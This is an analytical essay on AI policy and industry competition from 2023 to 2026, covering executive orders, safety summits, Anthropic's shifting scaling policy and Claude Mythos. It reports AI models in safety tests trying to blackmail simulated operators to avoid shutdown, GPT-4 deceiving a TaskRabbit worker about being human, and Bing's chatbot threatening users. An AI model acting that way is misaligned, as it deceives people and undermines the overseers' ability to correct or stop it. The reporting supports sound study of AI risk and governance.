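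The Commerce Department was also to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own definition, an interim one covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations on a cluster theoretically capable of 10²⁰ a second. The order used the same 10²⁶ threshold to decide which models American developers had to report themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many calculations, so officials who had seen GPT-4 were writing rules for its successors.

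Two days after Biden signed the order, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again, but no country took on enforceable duties to the others. They also agreed that national policies might differ and that regulation should be "pro-innovation and proportionate".

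They had different dangers in mind. In a speech in London during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether an elderly man's loss of his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him" (Fortune, 2024). She wanted governments to address such harms as well as the possible catastrophes that had prompted the meeting.

Fortune credited ChatGPT with making AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and Harris called in the heads of the leading companies within months. But the White House had published a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" the month before ChatGPT came out, and many of the people behind the two open letters had been worried for years before ChatGPT and GPT-4 got others to listen. That fits the idea that a demonstration has the most effect on people or institutions that already have proposals prepared.

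### Racing over the same systems

Google's managers treated ChatGPT as a threat to its search business. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that they had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 that an internal presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept when releasing AI products. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it because mistakes could damage the company's reputation.

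On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft unveiled one in its Bing search engine the next day. Within two days of Google's announcement, people noticed that an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

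Bing's chatbot was running on an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. During long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, so Microsoft limited the number of questions a user could ask in one session. Microsoft was learning from real use, as Altman had recommended, but while racing its competitors.

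The companies did not take the six-month pause either. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. When it presented the model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

Some people called for caution and joined the race at nearly the same time. Musk incorporated xAI two weeks before the date on the open letter he signed, and the company released its first chatbot that November. In April 2023, TechCrunch described a document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei signed the extinction statement the following month. He may have been sincere in both, since people can worry about the race and still compete in it if they think the winner will decide how safe AI is.

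The difference between 2023 and 2025 is therefore smaller than it appears from the official documents alone. In 2023, companies cooperated in their public statements and, to a small extent, by sharing information with each other and the government, but they were already competing to build and sell AI systems.

### OpenAI's forecast of the race

OpenAI had tried to predict some of this before it released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release would intensify racing, lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

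To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters chosen for their record in prediction competitions. They predicted how changes to the release, such as its timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They thought that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. It also doubted that a quiet announcement would achieve much, because recent releases had shown that people notice a new ability that is easy to use, even when the company says little about it. The obvious example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a research preview.

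Nobody can check the forecast directly, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only once. The system card also gives no probabilities, and OpenAI called its approach experimental. Unlike OpenAI, the forecasters did not have to weigh acceleration against the benefits of an earlier release. Still, the exercise is good evidence about what the company believed. Its managers knew before the launch that good forecasters expected a delay to slow the race, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the timing.

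In a separate analysis of other countries, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by increasing demand abroad for competing products. It also listed government innovation policies, the exchange of unwritten know-how between scientists, and export controls among the things that could speed up AI development. Two years later, some observers argued that American limits on chip exports had sped up DeepSeek's progress by forcing Chinese engineers to be inventive.

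The system card also quotes OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise Sutskever cited in his TED talk to help a rival that is close to AGI. A typical trigger for that help would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a company in a close race could easily argue that no rival had met the condition.

### The American turn in 2025

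Donald Trump, who won the presidency in November 2024, revoked Biden's order on the day he took office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). DeepSeek (2025) released R1 the same day, announcing that it performed on par with OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download, modify and sell it. In hindsight, it is easy to read the two events as one story, in which China caught up and America dropped its safety rules to stay ahead.

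The dates do not support that story:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's order on his first day in office |
| July 2024 | The Republican Party puts the promise in its platform |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the order, and DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 21, 2025 | Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers |
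| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs a second order, which makes "global AI dominance" American policy |
| January 27, 2025 | US stocks lose more than $1 trillion as investors react to R1 |

Trump made his promise more than 13 months before R1 was released, according to The Washington Times's (2024) account of the rally. Investors took a week to react to R1, and by then Trump had already signed both orders. In the second, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo anything that hindered American dominance. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention DeepSeek or China.

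DeepSeek did change how officials justified the policy. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", and David Sacks, his AI adviser, claimed it proved Trump had been right to revoke rules that, he said, held American companies back when China had nothing similar. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

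According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), Trump was alarmed by R1 but also saw it as a positive development, because American companies might find the same solution and avoid "spending billions and billions". DeepSeek said that training R1 had cost less than $6 million, though Meyer noted that this left out earlier research and experiments.

R1 could even have weakened the incentive to race. Robert Trager, who helped develop the model of races decided partly by luck, told Meyer that investors were selling because they thought a company could follow close behind the leader and still capture much of the gain. If so, spending ten times as much to be first would not be worth it. Trager added that nobody knew whether this was true. The leading companies kept increasing their spending. R1 also made any future agreement among American companies to slow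 down harder to reach, since a foreign competitor was now giving away a model almost as good as theirs.

Three weeks after R1's release, governments gathered in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. Before Trump was elected, France had already dropped the word "safety" from the name, calling it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain's government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

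In July 2025, the administration published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump had asked for. Most of its more than 90 recommendations were about removing rules, building data centers and power plants faster, and selling American AI to allies. But it also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It recommended that scientists with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their customers, which Biden's order had also sought. Trump's advisers had stopped talking about catastrophe from AI in general, but they kept some policies for specific dangers.

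Congress was less willing than the White House to remove AI rules. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. California then passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI safety law later that month.

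### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Researchers at competing companies were meanwhile working together more closely than they had in 2023. In July 2025, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among more than 40 scientists who wrote a paper on models that reason in words before answering. They urged developers not to train models in ways that would make this reasoning unreadable, because reading it sometimes lets people catch a model planning something harmful.

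In the joint safety test that Sutskever mentioned to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. They ran the tests in early summer 2025 and published their results on the same day in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of its usual safeguards for the other, so that the testers could see how the models behaved without them.

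OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safety training. When OpenAI asked questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's own models refused much less often and got more answers wrong.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with tasks such as developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to keep itself running, in scenarios designed to encourage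 this.

This was cooperation of the second kind, shared information. Each company let the other publish faults it found in its competitor's models, and Anthropic reported that its rival's models behaved as well as its own or better. But all the models were already on sale, so the companies revealed few secrets, and neither could have used the results to stop the other from releasing a dangerous model. Testing each other's models before release would have required much more trust.

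A few weeks before the two companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests. The episode fits Sutskever's narrower prediction that rivals would begin to collaborate on safety, but it also shows that such collaboration can have little effect on the race.

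### Why official policy changed

The change of government explains the revocation of Biden's order much better than DeepSeek does. Trump had promised long before to revoke it, and he did so on his first day, for reasons unrelated to a new Chinese model. The Republicans had objected in their platform that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". If Harris had won, R1 would have come out on the same day, and she would very probably have kept an order that she had promoted in London.

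But a change of party can't explain everything that happened in 2025. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, before either Trump's election or R1, and signed a milder one a year later. And in May 2026, the Trump administration arranged to test new models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal. A later order contains some tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

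Fear of China is harder to assess, because it affected both administrations. Biden restricted exports of advanced AI chips and tightened the restrictions just before he left office. The CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* shows that the title of his October 2024 memorandum included both American leadership and safety. On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen was already arguing in July 2024 that America should not "hamstring" itself with regulation while China advanced. DeepSeek's R1 made this argument more persuasive, and it may have influenced the action plan and the campaign against state laws. But Trump had committed to AI dominance before the stock market fell, so nobody can tell how different the plan would have been without R1.

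Companies also had commercial interests in AI in both periods. CIO Dive reported in May 2023 that businesses were rushing to adopt AI and that large companies' share prices rose when they announced AI projects. By 2025, far more money was involved. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025.

Investors also had more direct access to the government. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, and Horowitz said they had discussed the party's AI proposals with Trump at a dinner. Because AI investors helped the new government win and shape its policy, their influence cannot be separated from the change of government. Newsom's veto came after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors, which suggests that they could also influence Democrats.

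Altman's statements changed along with official policy. In May 2023, he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses. In May 2025, when a Republican senator asked him about requiring approval before release, he said it would be "disastrous". By then he had seen two more years of progress from closer than almost anyone. His change of position fits poorly with the view that exposure makes developers want stronger rules, but it doesn't explain why he changed. He had more revenue to protect, a new foreign competitor and a new administration to please, though he may also have believed what he said both times.

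The surveys give little support to habituation as an explanation. Public concern held steady after 2023, when it should have fallen if people had simply got used to AI. Officials might have got used to it even though the public did not, but there is too little survey data to tell. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials only in 2022 and 2023, and there is no comparable series for national policymakers.

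Officials may also have relaxed because the catastrophe they had heard about in 2023 did not come. That would have been a poor reason, because the warnings were mostly about future systems. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-4 was bad at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions, found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, though in one exercise it persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. A reader of these findings in 2023 would not have expected GPT-4 to cause a disaster by 2025.

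Smaller harms did occur. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, such as autonomous car crashes and hiring discrimination. These incidents were too scattered to work as a warning shot. They also did not resemble what the signers of the extinction statement feared, so an official could know about all of them and still conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

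Few officials gave that as their reason, however. Vance had told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that worries about AI were being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". He was objecting to who benefits from regulation, and that objection would apply whether or not the danger was real. Without better evidence of what officials believed, it is impossible to distinguish the absence of disaster from habituation as an explanation, because both predict that concern fades while nothing terrible happens.

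The reversal also counts against Roussel and colleagues' argument that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But in 2025 the United States government became less willing to regulate AI even though the public was no less worried, so such polls are a poor guide to what a state will do.

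American policy could change so quickly partly because the agreements of 2023 were easy to abandon. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the companies' promises as a bridge to government action. That action was an executive order, which lasted less than 15 months because a new president could end it with a signature, and Congress had not passed a law to replace it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, while American policy was turning toward competition. European officials also began to worry about competitiveness, but they could not cancel the Act quickly. When the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's other provisions in November 2025, it needed the agreement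 of the European Parliament and the member states.

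## Did companies keep their promises as models neared dangerous capabilities?

From 2023, the leading AI companies published their own safety policies, in which they set capability thresholds and promised to add safeguards or stop if their models reached them. The companies made these promises before they had seen the dangerous abilities, so the policies are a good test of Sutskever's prediction. If seeing a dangerous ability makes developers more careful, the companies should do at least what they promised when a model reaches a threshold.

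Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when their models came close to being useful for making biological weapons. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally before ever pausing under it.

### The original promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), placing the models of the time at ASL-2 and the next level of danger at ASL-3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

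OpenAI followed with a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies, including these three, promised to publish such policies. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set.

Each company chose its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and could rewrite its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defending the later changes pointed out that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

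### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards switched on, after evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that its modeling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI switched on comparable protections for its ChatGPT agent two months later.

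This is the clearest case of a company keeping such a promise. Anthropic acted before anyone had been hurt, on a test result that only suggested a danger. But it did not have to hold the model back. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model that had passed the threshold, once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and it had checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

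Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know in advance what to watch for. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, less than two months before releasing Claude Opus 4. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing.

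Eight days before the release, Anthropic also decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that a jailbreak was more likely to give many people unrestricted access. The argument may be sound, but it is less convincing because Anthropic was about to need the lower standard.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone deciding to weaken them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons for that period but still considered the risk low.

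### Anthropic drops the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise to pause and instead separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for AI developers can go much further than what it promises to do itself. If AI becomes able to speed up research dramatically, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that nobody, including the developer's chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promised to record all critical development work and have AI check the records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems.

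Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company that paces alone in the two-company game is in the same position, since it loses its share of the prize without making anyone safer. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

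Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic originally hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that such policies would become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, said that some of this had happened and some had not. GovAI notes that the policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law does not require companies to promise to pause.

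Anthropic also made new commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals on which it would publicly grade itself. If it relied heavily on the argument that rivals' models were dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, would have to approve the report. Any heavily redacted report on its most capable models would need an outside review.

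Critics thought this was a poor exchange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he expected Anthropic to mostly do what it believed was right.

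The employee is correct that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, but that does not restore the lost trust. In the two-company game, a company needs to trust its rival before it paces its own development, and a rival that watched Anthropic withdraw a promise before having to keep it has less reason to trust Anthropic's next promise.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their safety rules could depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google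 DeepMind had written that its adoption of the measures in its own policy might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy had contained a comparable clause since October 2024. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) writes that AI governance needs public, conditional rules of this kind, because others can then know in advance how a company will react. But he calls Anthropic's clause "a relaxation of commitments", because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards and did nothing to help anyone respond to the danger the rival had created.

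The 2026 policy goes further. It contains two promises to delay, and both apply only to models that could dramatically speed up research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
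- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. That is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, at least requires the company to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous.

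In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither promise applies, but this wording does not commit it to doing so.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research matters most for recursive self-improvement and is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic added one in October 2024, and by February 2026 the company defined it as the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

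The company rewrote the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, it meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, as long as automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

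Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would mean achieving two years of progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), in one year.

The July rewrite also specified that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it to the old rate, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold. It reasoned that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

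### How close was Anthropic?

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

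The August report was more cautious, but its public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

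In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. Still, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

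METR published a broader assessment the same day, after Anthropic gave it internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. Its main conclusions, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's combined benchmark index gave a narrower estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

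METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in. Staff said AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely by itself.

These ranges are too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below a threshold of 2. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have even less evidence to judge by.

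Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons could be true. Information about this danger is harder to share than information about jailbreaks because the evidence that would alarm a rival could also help it catch up.

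### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic announced its own decision in the documents for its share sale. On November 2, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 9, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on its observations of current models. Zinner notes that these two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

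A company that waits for test scores to show faster progress may add safeguards too late, because the research behind that progress will already be finished. Acting on expectations can avoid this delay, but Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody outside the company can check its forecast.

Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's own plans for stronger security, closer monitoring and better alignment tests, but did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The earlier filing also mentioned a possible policy update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks,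 as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the same share-sale documents show that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic was therefore warning investors about an ability that it also told them it needed.

### Did competition weaken the promises, or did experience improve them?

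One explanation of all these revisions is that companies promised restraint when it was cheap and backed out as it became expensive. Anthropic's own record gives this reading some support:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allows six months of accumulated improvements, up from three, between full assessments; an early ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
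| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each safety level's tests before reaching the level below |
| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause alone; adds risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside reviews |
| April 2026 | Says it may pause in other cases; lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
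| May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological weapons from giving experts significant help to replacing a world-leading specialist |
| July 2026 | Rules out counting AI that only offsets a slowdown toward the research threshold; lets fewer employees read unredacted risk reports |

Most of the changes to thresholds and safeguards in the table gave Anthropic more freedom, and several came shortly before it would have needed that freedom. The changes to oversight more often reduced its freedom, although the July limit on who could read full reports was an exception. Anthropic also declared the research threshold met four months after rewriting it, when it could have cited the uncertainty and waited, so it did not set every threshold too high to be met.

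The more favorable explanation is that Anthropic learned from using the policy. It found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their tests, and that fixed lists of safeguards went out of date. Public goals may also work better than rigid rules. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic graded the result itself and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. It had planned a similar measure, among others, for the research threshold, so part of that work was ready when it declared the threshold met.

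Anthropic's most visible acts of restraint in 2026 were also voluntary. It withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although none of the four thresholds in its policy concerned hacking. It did not present the later training delay as a policy requirement. A company that only wanted to escape its promises would have had little reason to withhold the model or delay training.

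But Anthropic's experience supports flexible tests much better than it supports dropping the pause. No company had tried pausing alone under such a policy and found that it achieved nothing. Anthropic was predicting what competitors would do, and it may be correct, but people could have reasoned the same way about races in 2023. Since then, mainly, competition had become fiercer and regulation had not arrived as Anthropic had hoped. The evidence therefore favors competition as the explanation for dropping the pause.

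Mengesha describes a way to avoid choosing between rigid promises and complete freedom. He expects companies to do too little for safety unless they can see and rely on each other's plans. Vague thresholds make this worse. In experiments simulating climate negotiations, players' contributions collapse when they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI companies face a similar problem with a research threshold that Anthropic struggles to define.

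He tentatively proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specified emergencies, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the company would do and what resources it would commit. Regulators could reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or computing power, and companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. The bonds would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise before the threshold arrived, unless the registry also charged companies for withdrawing.

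## How did Claude Mythos change United States policy in 2026?

The response to Claude Mythos is the clearest case so far of officials reacting to something they could see an AI system do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Within a month, the White House, which had mocked worries about AI safety, was discussing whether the government should examine new models before their release. This fit Sutskever's prediction that governments would want to do something. But the reviews the White House set up were voluntary, and when it did compel a company to act, it made the company cut off foreigners' access to the models, including that of allies who had helped to test them.

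### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

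Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Any company that kept improving its programming models could therefore expect them to develop the same abilities, and Anthropic predicted that other companies' models soon would.

The company withheld the model because attackers could use it as easily as defenders, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, seven other partners, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems first. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

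This combined costly restraint with shared information, and it benefited a direct competitor, Google, among others. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, until it released a version with stronger safeguards in June. It also stood to gain, since partners would pay for the model once their free use ran out. In the same announcement, Anthropic drew a competitive conclusion as well, arguing that Mythos was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

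The head start was short. Four weeks after the announcement, Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

### Alarm in Washington

The Trump administration had spent its first year dismissing warnings of this kind. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

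In February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After Mythos, administration officials began looking for ways around that designation so that agencies could use the model. The National Security Agency used it to search Microsoft's products for flaws.

In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that Mythos was taking up almost all of his colleagues' time. According to MeriTalk, he suggested that companies might in future release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA, the American medicines regulator, can keep a drug off the market.

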